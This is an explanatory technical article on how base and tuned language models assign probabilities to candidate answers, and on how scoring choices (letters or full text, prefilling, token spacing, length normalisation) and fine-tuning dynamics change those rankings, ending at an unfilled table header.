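# How instruction tuning and preference optimisation change a language model's ranking of answers

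## What it means for a language model to rank answers

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. These probabilities rank any set of answers to a question from most to least probable, even if nobody asks the model to choose between them. Developers first train a base model to predict the text of a very large corpus. They then train it further on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and on judgements that one answer is better than another (preference optimisation), which produces a tuned model of the kind used in chat assistants. Both kinds of further training change the model's probabilities, so both can change how it ranks answers.

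### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe the computation in two parts. A neural network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and a matrix then turns that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the results:

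P(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

The probabilities add up to one, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall by the same total. But the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the sum in the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other. If the logit of "Canberra" exceeds that of "Sydney" by 0.69, "Canberra" is about twice as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

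Most answers run to several tokens. The model gives a probability for the first token after the prompt, then for the second token after the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Multiplying token probabilities soon produces very small numbers, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, given the prompt. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. Log-likelihoods are zero or negative, and an answer is more probable when its log-likelihood is closer to zero.

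The log-odds between two answers is the log-likelihood of one minus that of the other. Its sign shows which answer ranks higher, and its size shows by how much. A size of 0.69 nats means the higher-ranked answer is twice as probable as the other, 2.30 nats means ten times, and 6.91 nats means a thousand times.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the candidates are a right answer, a wrong one, a polite hedge and an off-topic remark. The token probabilities below are invented, and the final full stop counts as a token.

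| Answer | Token probabilities | Probability | Log-likelihood (nats) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 0.40 × 0.90 | 0.36 | −1.02 | 1 |
| Sydney. | 0.20 × 0.90 | 0.18 | −1.71 | 2 |
| I am not sure. | 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.90 | 0.0054 | −5.22 | 3 |
| Bananas are yellow. | 0.0001 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.90 | 0.0000054 | −12.13 | 4 |

The right answer's log-probability is 0.69 nats higher than the wrong answer's. The wrong answer's is 3.51 nats higher than the hedge's, although many people would prefer an admission of ignorance to a false capital. The ranking reflects how probable each text is, and quality affects it only to the extent that training has made good answers probable.

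The first token accounts for 9.21 of the 12.13 nats that "Bananas are yellow." loses, and what follows "Bananas" is ordinary English. The hedge loses 3.00 nats on "I" and another 2.23 on the next four tokens, since each further token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. Many evaluators therefore divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation.

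The ranking also applies to strings rather than meanings, so an answer's rank can depend on how it is written. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about the most populous nation in North America. When the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. When "USA" is replaced with the rare spelling "U.S. of A.", "Canada" ranks higher, because most of the probability for the right country goes to spellings that are not among the options.

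### Order, gaps and total probability

The four answers in the table add up to 0.545. The other 0.455 belongs to strings that nobody listed, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Training can therefore change the order of the listed answers, the gaps between neighbours in that order (measured in nats), or the total probability that the listed answers hold between them. Any one of these can move while the other two stay put:

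| Case | Canberra. | Sydney. | I am not sure. | Bananas are yellow. | Gap, 1st to 2nd | Gap, 2nd to 3rd | Listed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.0054 | 0.0000054 | 0.69 | 3.51 | 0.545 |
| Only the order changes | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.0054 | 0.0000054 | 0.69 | 3.51 | 0.545 |
| Only the gaps change | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.0054 | 0.0000054 | 1.61 | 2.81 | 0.545 |
| Only the total changes | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.0081 | 0.0000081 | 0.69 | 3.51 | 0.818 |

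When "Canberra." and "Sydney." swap ranks, the log-odds of "Canberra." over "Sydney." falls from +0.69 to −0.69, and a test that counts right answers shows a new error. When only the gaps change, "Canberra." goes from twice to five times as probable as "Sydney.", but the test result stays the same. When only the total probability of the listed answers changes, each answer's log-probability rises by 0.41 nats and the log-odds between them stay the same. The log-probability of "Canberra." rises in both of the last two cases, by 0.22 and 0.41 nats, so a researcher who tracked only that number could not tell that "Canberra." had become more probable relative to the other answers only in the first.

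Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, call the listed total the probability mass on answer choices. Their definition assumes that no listed answer is the beginning of another. Otherwise the shorter answer's probability already includes the longer one's, and the sum counts some text twice. (The full stops in the example prevent this.)

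Unlisted wordings can change which answer ranks first only if their total probability is at least as large as the difference between the top two listed answers. If the best listed answer has probability 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise the runner-up to only 0.45, even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up. At the starting point in the table, unlisted wordings have a total probability of 0.455 and the difference is 0.18, so other ways of naming Sydney could in principle make Sydney the more probable city. In the last row, the total is 0.182 and the difference is 0.27, so they could not.

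Researchers often summarise the difference between two models with one number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers drawn from the first model, of that model's log-probability for the answer minus the second model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, but it does not directly measure changes in ranking. Measured against the starting point, the model that swaps "Canberra." and "Sydney." has a divergence of 0.12 nats. The model that raises the four answers' total probability reorders none of them, yet its divergence is 0.17 nats if the probabilities of all the unlisted strings shrink by the same factor.

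### What each stage of training uses

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting its parameters to raise the log-likelihood of each next token in the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then go through a shorter stage that adds long documents. Nothing in such data marks an answer as bad. Training on a web page that names Sydney as Australia's capital raises the probability of "Sydney" in the same way that a correct page does for "Canberra". Developers can leave out the first page or repeat the second, but otherwise a wrong answer loses probability only because the softmax probabilities must add up to one.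 Olmo 3's base models also learn from instruction data and written-out reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in the 100-billion-token stage.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same next-token loss but changes the data to prompts paired with good responses. Developers format these with a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark user and assistant turns. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the prompt tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' questions. He puts the useful scale at around a million prompts. People write some of the responses, and other models generate many more. Here too, no example is labelled "bad". Training on the response "Canberra." raises the probability of that string, but the data do not specify whether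 that probability should come from "Sydney." or from "I am not sure."

Preference optimisation is the first of these stages in which the data mark one answer as worse than another. Each example holds a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues distinguish on-policy pairs, which are sampled from the model being trained, from off-policy pairs, which come from an existing dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the older form of the method, in which people compare several responses from the instruction-tuned model and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual reward model gives each response a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Reinforcement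 learning then raises the probability of high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference model, normally the instruction-tuned one. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves, with a loss that falls as the log-odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one increase.

"Worse" in these data means worse than the other response in the pair. In an extreme case, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) pairs a response from a model with 3 billion parameters with one from a sibling half that size, and labels the larger model's response as preferred without a judge reading either. Ettinger and colleagues built their own preference data on the same idea. A rejected response can therefore be correct, and a preferred one can be wrong. For example, a pair in which "Sydney." is preferred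 to "Bananas are yellow." would teach the model to favour "Sydney."

Many developers now add a round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each response, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution of a mathematics problem. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical stages of current training, and Ettinger and colleagues apply them in that order. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generates its own responses, and training lowers the probability of those that score below a baseline. A wrong answer can now count as bad because it fails the check, without a person comparing it with anything. Commercial developers also repeat stages with new data, so the tuned model that users meet may have been through several rounds.

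### Scoring answers and reading generated text

In a likelihood-based evaluation, the evaluator fixes the list of answers in advance, feeds the model the prompt followed by each answer in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because each token's probability is conditioned on the prompt and the preceding tokens of the given answer, even if the model would have written different ones. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. In a generation-based evaluation, the model writes its own answer one token at a time, either sampling from its predicted probabilities or taking the most probable token at each step. A person, a program or another model then reads the text and decides which answer it contains.

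Sampling and scoring give information about different parts of the distribution. In a hundred responses sampled from the starting model in the example, about 36 will begin with "Canberra." and 18 with "Sydney." The hedge will appear once in roughly 185 samples and the bananas once in 185,000, so nobody reading generated text would learn how those two compare, while scoring can compare them with one calculation for each. But scoring the four listed strings gives no information about the other 45 or so responses in the hundred, which a user of the model would often see.

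Each method has practical problems. Generated text needs a parser, and a rigid one can miss a correct choice inside a conversational sentence (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*). The result can also vary with the sampling settings, whereas a log-likelihood is the same on every run, apart from small numerical differences. Likelihood scoring depends on which string the evaluator scores. Lambert notes that for a multiple-choice question it could be the letter of the option or the full text of the answer, and the two may rank the answers differently.

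Scoring also requires access to token probabilities. Raimondi and colleagues scored open models by length-normalised likelihood, but the interfaces they used for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 do not expose the probabilities. They instead asked these models for a number in a fixed format and marked any other output as wrong, so their accuracy table compares results from two different measurements. For models that reason at length before answering, a score taken straight after the prompt measures the answer's probability at a point where the model would normally have started its reasoning. The probability of the same answer after that reasoning may be very different.

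## Scoring the same answers in both models

To find out how tuning changed a ranking, an evaluator scores the same list of answers in the base model and the tuned model. The evaluator fixes the candidate answers, chooses a prompt form for each model, computes the token log-probabilities, combines different spellings of the same answer, normalises the scores, and compares the results. Most of these steps involve a choice that can change the scores as much as tuning does.

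### Letters or full answers

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard for base models, describes the two usual formats for multiple-choice questions. In the letter format, the prompt labels the options A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. In the full-text format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores each answer as a continuation.

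Scoring each option's letter instead of its full text avoids differences in length, because each letter is a single token, and competition from synonyms. It also lets the model read all the options first, so one such as "none of the above" makes sense. But the model must be able to connect letters with options. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the eight weakest scored near chance with letters but above chance with full text. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with full text. If a base model cannot yet use letters and its tuned version can, comparing them by letter mostly measures that new skill.

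Gu and colleagues score each model on both the full text of the answers and their letters, and keep the better result. That rule suits a leaderboard, but a before-and-after comparison could then pair a base model's full-text score with a tuned model's letter score. Wiegreffe and colleagues also recommend a different format for each kind of model, with no listed options for models trained only on next-token prediction and lettered options for instruction-tuned ones. To measure the change from tuning, an evaluator can run both models in both formats and check whether the conclusion holds in each.

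The format also affects how a model ranks the wrong answers. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 questions with records of which options students chose. They correlated the students' choices among the wrong options with the probabilities models gave those options. For a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.365 with letters and 0.162 with full text. The model and the questions were the same, so much of a model's apparent ranking of wrong answers depends on the format.

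### Where the answer begins

A base model continues text, so evaluators usually give it a plain completion prompt that ends in "Answer:", often after a few solved examples. A tuned model normally receives its input through a chat template. Giving both models the plain prompt keeps the input identical, but the tuned model doesn't get its usual format. The scores better reflect normal use if each model gets its own format, but evaluators then need extra runs to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of tuning.

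An example answer in the prompt can shift the ranking too. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave tuned models survey questions with a format example that ended in "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B Chat then gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a single letter.

Inside the chat template, the evaluator can score answers at the start of the assistant's turn, but tuned models often open with something other than the answer. Wang and colleagues compared the most probable letter at that position with the answer in the text the model then wrote. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the two differed for 51.4% of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat and 9.0% with Mixtral 8x7B. Llama's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by first token and 41.0% when scored by text. On survey questions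 about public issues, the mismatch for the same Llama model reached 66.2%, partly because it often refused to answer, so a candidate list without a refusal would leave out one of its most probable responses.

Those models date from 2023, but newer ones are at least as rigid in how they begin their answers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gives a single opening token a probability of 0.995 on mathematics word problems, while the base model spreads its probability more widely. The experiment then forced each model to start with less probable tokens. The tuned model's share of correct solutions barely changed down to the twentieth-ranked token, whose probability was about 3 in 10 million. The probabilities it gave these opening tokens were therefore almost no guide to which ones led to correct solutions.

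The alternative is prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the assistant's turn and scores what follows. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) began each turn with a phrase that introduced the answer, and tested eight tuned models on 14 benchmarks. Prefilling raised average accuracy by 1.8 points for Ministral 8B, the smallest gain, and by 25.9 points for Gemma 2 9B, the largest. On MMLU, Gemma 2 rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. An evaluator who scored it only without the prefill could have concluded that tuning had destroyed most of its knowledge. Asking for the answer in the user's prompt was less dependable. It raised Gemma 2 to 70.2% but lowered Mistral Nemo 12B from 65.1% to 58.1%.

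A completion prompt that ends in "Answer:" fixes where the answer begins, so the fair counterpart for a tuned model is a prefilled turn. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, paired the two in a study of how base and tuned models distribute probability over the integers from 1 to N when asked for a random one. However, prefilling measures what the model would answer if it had begun with the evaluator's words, which a user may never see. Letting the model write its own opening is better for measuring how it behaves in use, provided that the evaluator also reads the generated text.

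### From tokens to answers

The evaluator computes the token log-probabilities by teacher forcing, before applying any temperature setting or truncation, because these settings change the sampling and should be held fixed when comparing models. Both models should also run at the same numerical precision. Ansari repeated the measurements on two machines with different number formats, and at temperature 1 the most probable integer was the same on both in 97.4% of 542 comparisons. Tiny rounding differences can reverse the order of two almost equally probable answers, so such a reversal is weak evidence that training changed anything.

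The next step is to add up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings. Most tokenisers have one token for "17" and another for "17" with a space in front, and the model gives each its own probability. Which one gets more depends on whether the prompt ends at the start of a turn or in the middle of a line. Suppose a base model, after "Answer:", gives 0.30 to the form with the space and 0.02 to the form without it, while the tuned model, at the start of its turn, gives them 0.02 and 0.30. An evaluator who scored only the form with the space would report a fall of 2.71 nats in log-probability, even though the total probability of answering 17 is 0.32 in both models.

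The probabilities of the two spellings must be added before taking the logarithm, since they are separate ways of giving the same answer. Ansari adds the bare and spaced forms of each integer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds four forms of a word such as "red", with and without a capital letter and with and without the space. Neither sum includes every way of writing the answer. A model could also write "17" as a "1" followed by a "7", even if its vocabulary has a single token for the number, so Ansari's totals are lower bounds.

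Answers that overlap, because one is the beginning of another, need a further step. In a tokeniser that splits numbers into digits, suppose that the token "1" has probability 0.40, and that after it the model stops with probability 0.05 and writes "7" with probability 0.50. Without a stop term, "1" scores 0.40 and "17" scores 0.20. If the model stops after "17" with probability 0.95, the complete answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.19, and the order reverses. Ansari's formula therefore includes the probability of stopping:

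P(answer) = sum over spellings of [P(tokens of the spelling | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, spelling)]

Words have the same problem as numbers. The token for "car" does not show whether the word has ended or will continue as "carpet". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that when tokens include the space before a word, multiplying token probabilities can give word probabilities that add up to more than one. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) also states that this product is not enough for tokenisers that mark the beginnings of words.

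The definition of stopping must be the same for both models. A base model usually ends an answer line with a newline and a tuned model with a special end-of-turn token, so Ansari counts either of these, or the end-of-text token, as stopping. This slightly inflates the score of a chat model that would have used the newline to begin an explanation.

### How much probability the valid answers hold

Dividing each candidate's probability by the total for all candidates (the valid-answer mass) gives a distribution over valid answers, which evaluators can compare between models. But this distribution doesn't show whether valid answers make up nearly all of the model's responses or almost none.

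The problem can be extreme in reasoning models. With its default chat template, the small model Qwen3-0.6B starts its turn with a token that opens a reasoning block. Ansari measured that token's probability at 0.99965 and the valid-answer mass at the same position at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. A ranking computed there describes only the roughly one response in 170 trillion in which the model skips its reasoning and writes a bare number, and Ansari considers a distribution built from such small values numerically meaningless. He closed the reasoning block in the template before scoring. With the block closed and a free opening, the most probable first token was "Sure", at 0.407. Closing the block makes scoring possible, but the result may not hold for the model's normal reasoning mode.

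Less extreme values can also mislead. The base version of Mistral 7B produced Ansari's most uniform distribution over the integers from 1 to 30, but its valid-answer mass was 0.027. With a prefilled turn, the tuned Mistral gave high probability to a digit (0.797 for "3" when the range was 1 to 5) but then almost never stopped, which left a mass below 0.00005. Ansari discarded results with a mass below 0.0001 and excluded those below 0.10 from the main comparisons. The 0.10 threshold is a judgement call, so readers need the mass for each model to see what a comparison covers.

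Mass mainly measures whether the model answers in the expected form, which tuning changes a great deal, so a high mass does not show that the ranking is good. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the effects of the question and the listed options separately on MMLU. Showing the options without the question raised the average mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised the mass by only about 3 points but accuracy by about 12.

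Sampling is a useful check because a tokenisation mistake produces plausible numbers with no warning. Ansari tried this on only one tuned model in one setting, generating 5,000 responses. The valid-answer mass in the sample was 0.144, against a computed value of 0.150.

### The space before the letter

Even a single answer letter can be scored as either of two tokens: the letter with a space before it, if the prompt ends in "Answer:", or the bare letter, if the prompt already includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on 15 models. It also reports the expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, so a lower value is better.

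| Model | Accuracy on MMLU, bare letter | Accuracy, space with letter | Calibration error, bare letter | Calibration error, space with letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 67.28 | 68.73 | 4.19 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 57.43 | 57.77 | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
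| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

All 15 models were more accurate when the letter's token included the space, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. Calibration improved for most models, but not for the tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The choice of token also changed the top-ranked model, from Llama 3.1 70B with bare letters to Qwen 2.5 72B with the spaced form. The largest gain in the study was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. It appears under TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, in the results table but under HellaSwag in the text.

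The differences within each pair matter more for comparing base and tuned models. The tuned Gemma 3 4B is 1.18 points more accurate than its base model with bare letters, but 0.18 points less accurate with the spaced form. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B leads its base model by 5.81 points with bare letters and 4.80 with the spaced form. Using one form for the base Llama and the other for the tuned one would give a lead of either 3.35 or 7.26 points, depending on which model got which form. The spaced form is the better default because it is how the tokeniser would encode the finished line.

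### Raw totals, averages and corrections

Full-text answers differ in length and in how common their wording is, so evaluators often adjust the raw log-likelihood. Dividing it by the number of tokens can reverse an order completely. Take the question about Australia's capital again, with one of the previously unlisted answers added and invented probabilities for its seven tokens of 0.10, 0.80, 0.95, 0.95, 0.98, 0.85 and 0.95:

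| Answer | Tokens | Log-likelihood (nats) | Rank | Average per token | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 2 | −1.02 | 1 | −0.51 | 2 |
| Sydney. | 2 | −1.71 | 2 | −0.86 | 3 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 7 | −2.86 | 3 | −0.41 | 1 |

The wrong city, "Sydney.", beats the correct sentence by 1.15 nats on raw score, but the sentence ranks first on average score. Both calculations are right. The raw-score gap means that the model would write "Sydney." about three times as often as the sentence. Words that are easy to predict once the sentence has started raise its average, so a long answer with many routine words can outrank a short, more probable one.

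The reason averaging so often improves accuracy is not settled. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the softmax may leave too much probability on irrelevant tokens at every step, which would penalise long answers unfairly. They also point out that tokenisers tend to produce tokens of similar frequency, so the number of tokens roughly indicates how rare a string is. Some evaluators divide by the number of characters instead, which makes scores comparable between models with different tokenisers. However, on yes-or-no questions this slightly favours "yes", because it has one more letter than "no".

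Holtzman and colleagues deal with rarity directly. They use the term surface form competition for the effect that put "U.S. of A." below "Canada": different strings for the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. Their correction subtracts the log-likelihood of the same answer after a short prompt without the question:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question-free prompt)

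A rare answer gets a low score in both terms, so its rarity largely cancels, leaving how much the question raised its probability. One test of whether competition was the cause reversed cause-and-effect items, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each candidate. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-likelihoods of about −16 and −20 as explanations for a bar's closing. When the explanations came first and the model scored the closing instead, the closing's log-likelihood was about −12 after either one.

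No single score is best everywhere, as Holtzman and colleagues' accuracy figures for the largest GPT-3 model show:

| Benchmark | Raw total | Average per token | Corrected for the question-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Gu and colleagues attribute the differences to the questions. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, has oddly worded options. In HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, many wrong options are themselves strange, so dividing out how natural a text is discards useful evidence. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases. They therefore fix a method for each benchmark, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still follows their assignments, with "Answer:" as the question-free prompt.

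The correction is less useful for tuned models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always helped when the prompt did not list the options, but that it generally lowered accuracy for the strongest tuned models they tested, which did best with the options listed. They had no closely matched pairs of base and tuned models, so the result does not isolate the effect of tuning. Also, if tuning makes "I am not sure." more probable after every prompt, the correction subtracts that increase, which may be the change the evaluator wants to find.

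Subtracting one model's raw log-likelihood for an answer from the other's cancels any fixed penalty for length or rare wording, which remains when different answers are compared within a single model. Length normalisation can change the gap between two answers even when their log-odds stay the same. Suppose training doubles the first-token probability of both "Sydney." and the seven-token sentence and leaves the later tokens alone. Their log-odds stay at 1.15 nats, but the short answer gains 0.35 nats per token and the long one 0.10, so the difference between their averages shrinks from 0.45 to 0.20. Averages are still useful for summarising many responses of different lengths, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) uses them to compare base and tuned models on the same training examples. For a ranking, it is safest to report the raw shift together with the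 answers' order under each scoring method.

### Measuring the change

Suppose tuning changes the probabilities of the four original answers as follows. The base probabilities are the ones used earlier, and the tuned ones are again invented. The log-odds are measured against "Sydney."

| Answer | Base probability | Tuned probability | Base log-odds | Tuned log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
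| Canberra. | 0.36 | 0.80 | +0.69 | +3.69 | +3.00 |
| Sydney. | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I am not sure. | 0.0054 | 0.10 | −3.51 | +1.61 | +5.12 |
| Bananas are yellow. | 0.0000054 | 0.00000003 | −10.41 | −13.41 | −3.00 |

The shift in log-odds is the most detailed measure, since it shows how far each pair moved and in which direction. However, the starting value is also needed to tell whether the order changed. A shift of 3.00 nats left the rank of "Canberra." unchanged, but a smaller shift could have reversed a closer pair. The measure also gives equal weight to answers that nobody will ever see. For example, the log-odds of the bananas answer against "Sydney." shifted as much as those of "Canberra." against "Sydney."

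The share of pairs reversed measures only changes of order. Here it is one in six, because the hedge moved above the wrong city and every other pair kept its order. The share doesn't reflect the large gain for "Canberra.", and a near-tie that flipped by 0.01 nats would count as much as this shift of 5.12 nats. It also depends on which candidates are listed. Without the answer about bananas, which ranks last in both models, the share would be one in three, so an evaluator can make two models' rankings look more similar by adding absurd candidates.

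Rank correlation condenses the two orders into one number from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, Kendall's version equals one minus twice the share of pairs reversed, or 0.67 here. Spearman's version, which gives more weight to answers that move several places, is 0.80. Neither reflects the size of the gaps between probabilities, and with only four answers a single swap changes both substantially. Pearson's correlation, calculated on the probabilities, does reflect the gaps, but one or two very probable answers can dominate it.

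Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. When the probabilities are divided by the valid-answer mass, the distance here is 0.31. Ansari uses the same measure for distance from a uniform distribution and finds that every usable tuned model was further from uniform than its base model. The measure is easy to interpret, but changes among improbable answers barely affect it. The bananas, for example, contribute about 0.000005 to the total. The distance can also be large when no answer changes rank, as when a model concentrates its probability on an answer that was already first. Because of the division, it also doesn't reflect the rise in the four answers' combined probability from 0.545 to 0.92.

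## What instruction tuning does to the scores of answers it never saw

Instruction tuning minimises the negative log-likelihood of a demonstrated response, and no other response appears in the loss. The scores of other responses still change because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, and because the same parameters produce the predictions for every prompt.

### One training step on four options

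The adding-up constraint is easiest to follow for a single token. If the demonstrated token is k, the loss is

loss = −log P(token k) = −(logit k) + log [sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j]

The first term changes only with the logit of token k. The second changes with every logit, at a rate equal to that token's probability. The gradient for each logit is therefore the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others:

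gradient for logit i = P(token i) − target i

Training moves each logit against its gradient. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out the exact result of one step for a simplified model in which training changes only the final layer. To get the new probabilities, multiply each old one by e to the power of its logit change, then divide by the total so that they add up to one again. Here is a step of size 1 on four options with invented probabilities, where the demonstration is "Canberra":

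| Option | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.536 | +0.58 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.238 | −0.52 |
| Melbourne | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.145 | −0.32 |
| Perth | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.080 | −0.22 |

"Canberra" overtakes "Sydney", and the three other options all lose probability. "Sydney" loses the most because it started with the most, so its lead over "Melbourne" shrinks from 0.69 to 0.49 nats. The three stay in the same order. In this simplified model they always will if the step size is 1 or less, because the step reduces the log-odds between two undemonstrated options by at most the difference between their probabilities, and the log-odds are always at least that large.

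The undemonstrated options always lose probability in total, but any one of them can gain. Suppose the model starts out confident and wrong, with "Sydney" at 0.90, "Canberra" at 0.05, "Melbourne" at 0.04 and "Perth" at 0.01. The same step lowers "Sydney" to 0.673 and raises "Canberra" to 0.238, but it also raises "Melbourne" to 0.071 and "Perth" to 0.018. "Sydney" loses more probability than "Canberra" gains, and the other two cities share the difference.

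When many demonstrations share a context but continue it differently, their gradients average to the predicted probabilities minus the frequencies in the data, so training moves the model towards those frequencies. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the same analysis, trains a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary on sequences drawn from a uniform distribution. The model's predictions become flatter, as they should with uniform data. Ren concludes that positive examples scatter probability, but demonstrations that nearly all begin with the same word would concentrate it on that word.

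### How a step on one answer changes another

To extend the analysis from one token to whole answers after different prompts, Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a training step into three factors. For a small learning rate,

change in log-probabilities of the observed answer ≈ −(learning rate) × A × K × G

The error signal G is the gradient derived above (prediction minus target) for each token of the demonstrated response. It is large where the model gave the demonstrated token a low probability and close to zero where that probability was already near 1.

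K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity between the trained example and the observed one. It converts logit errors on the trained example into logit changes on the observed example. It is the product of two gradient matrices, one for each example, that record how every logit responds to every parameter. Two examples are similar in this sense if the same parameter changes affect both, which need not match human judgements of similarity. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, for instance, a training step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9.

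The term A depends only on the model's current prediction for the observed answer. It takes the change in each token's logit and subtracts the average change across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability therefore rises only if its logit rises by more than this average.

For a language model, each example is a prompt and a response, and the formula adds up the effects of all the tokens in the demonstrated response. The decomposition can therefore show how training on one response to a question affects another response to the same question. Suppose the demonstration is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the observed answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Both answers start with the same five tokens in the same context, so the step raises the probabilities of those tokens in both. At the sixth token, the demonstration has "Canberra", so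 the step lowers the logit of "Sydney". The wrong sentence's score still rises if the five gains outweigh the drop at the sixth token. The short answer "Sydney." differs from the demonstration at the first token, so it has no such gains.

Ren and Sutherland describe this as an upward pressure on responses similar to the demonstrated one and a downward pressure on all others. They attribute the downward pressure to the fact that the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. Applied to whole responses, this constraint would have almost no effect. In one of their runs, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrated responses rose from about −130 to −90. A response at −90 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so raising it to that level takes almost no probability from the others. The downward pressure must therefore operate token by token, as Ren describes it in the thesis.

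The method also assumes that the relative similarities stay fairly stable during training. Computing K in full for a language model takes too much compute, so Ren and Sutherland estimated a lower bound on its size from the observed changes in log-probability, and found that the bound was relatively stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) supports the assumption more directly. It reports measurements in which K changed in size during fine-tuning but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its starting value. If this holds generally, the base model's gradients already contain much of the information about which answers a demonstration will make more likely.

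### Tracking other responses during training

Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on only the preferred ("chosen") responses from 5,000 examples in each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared up to 14 kinds of response and scored them after every 25 updates (100 examples). The main changes in score, averaged over the 500 prompts, were as follows.

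| Response scored after the prompt | Path of its log-likelihood |
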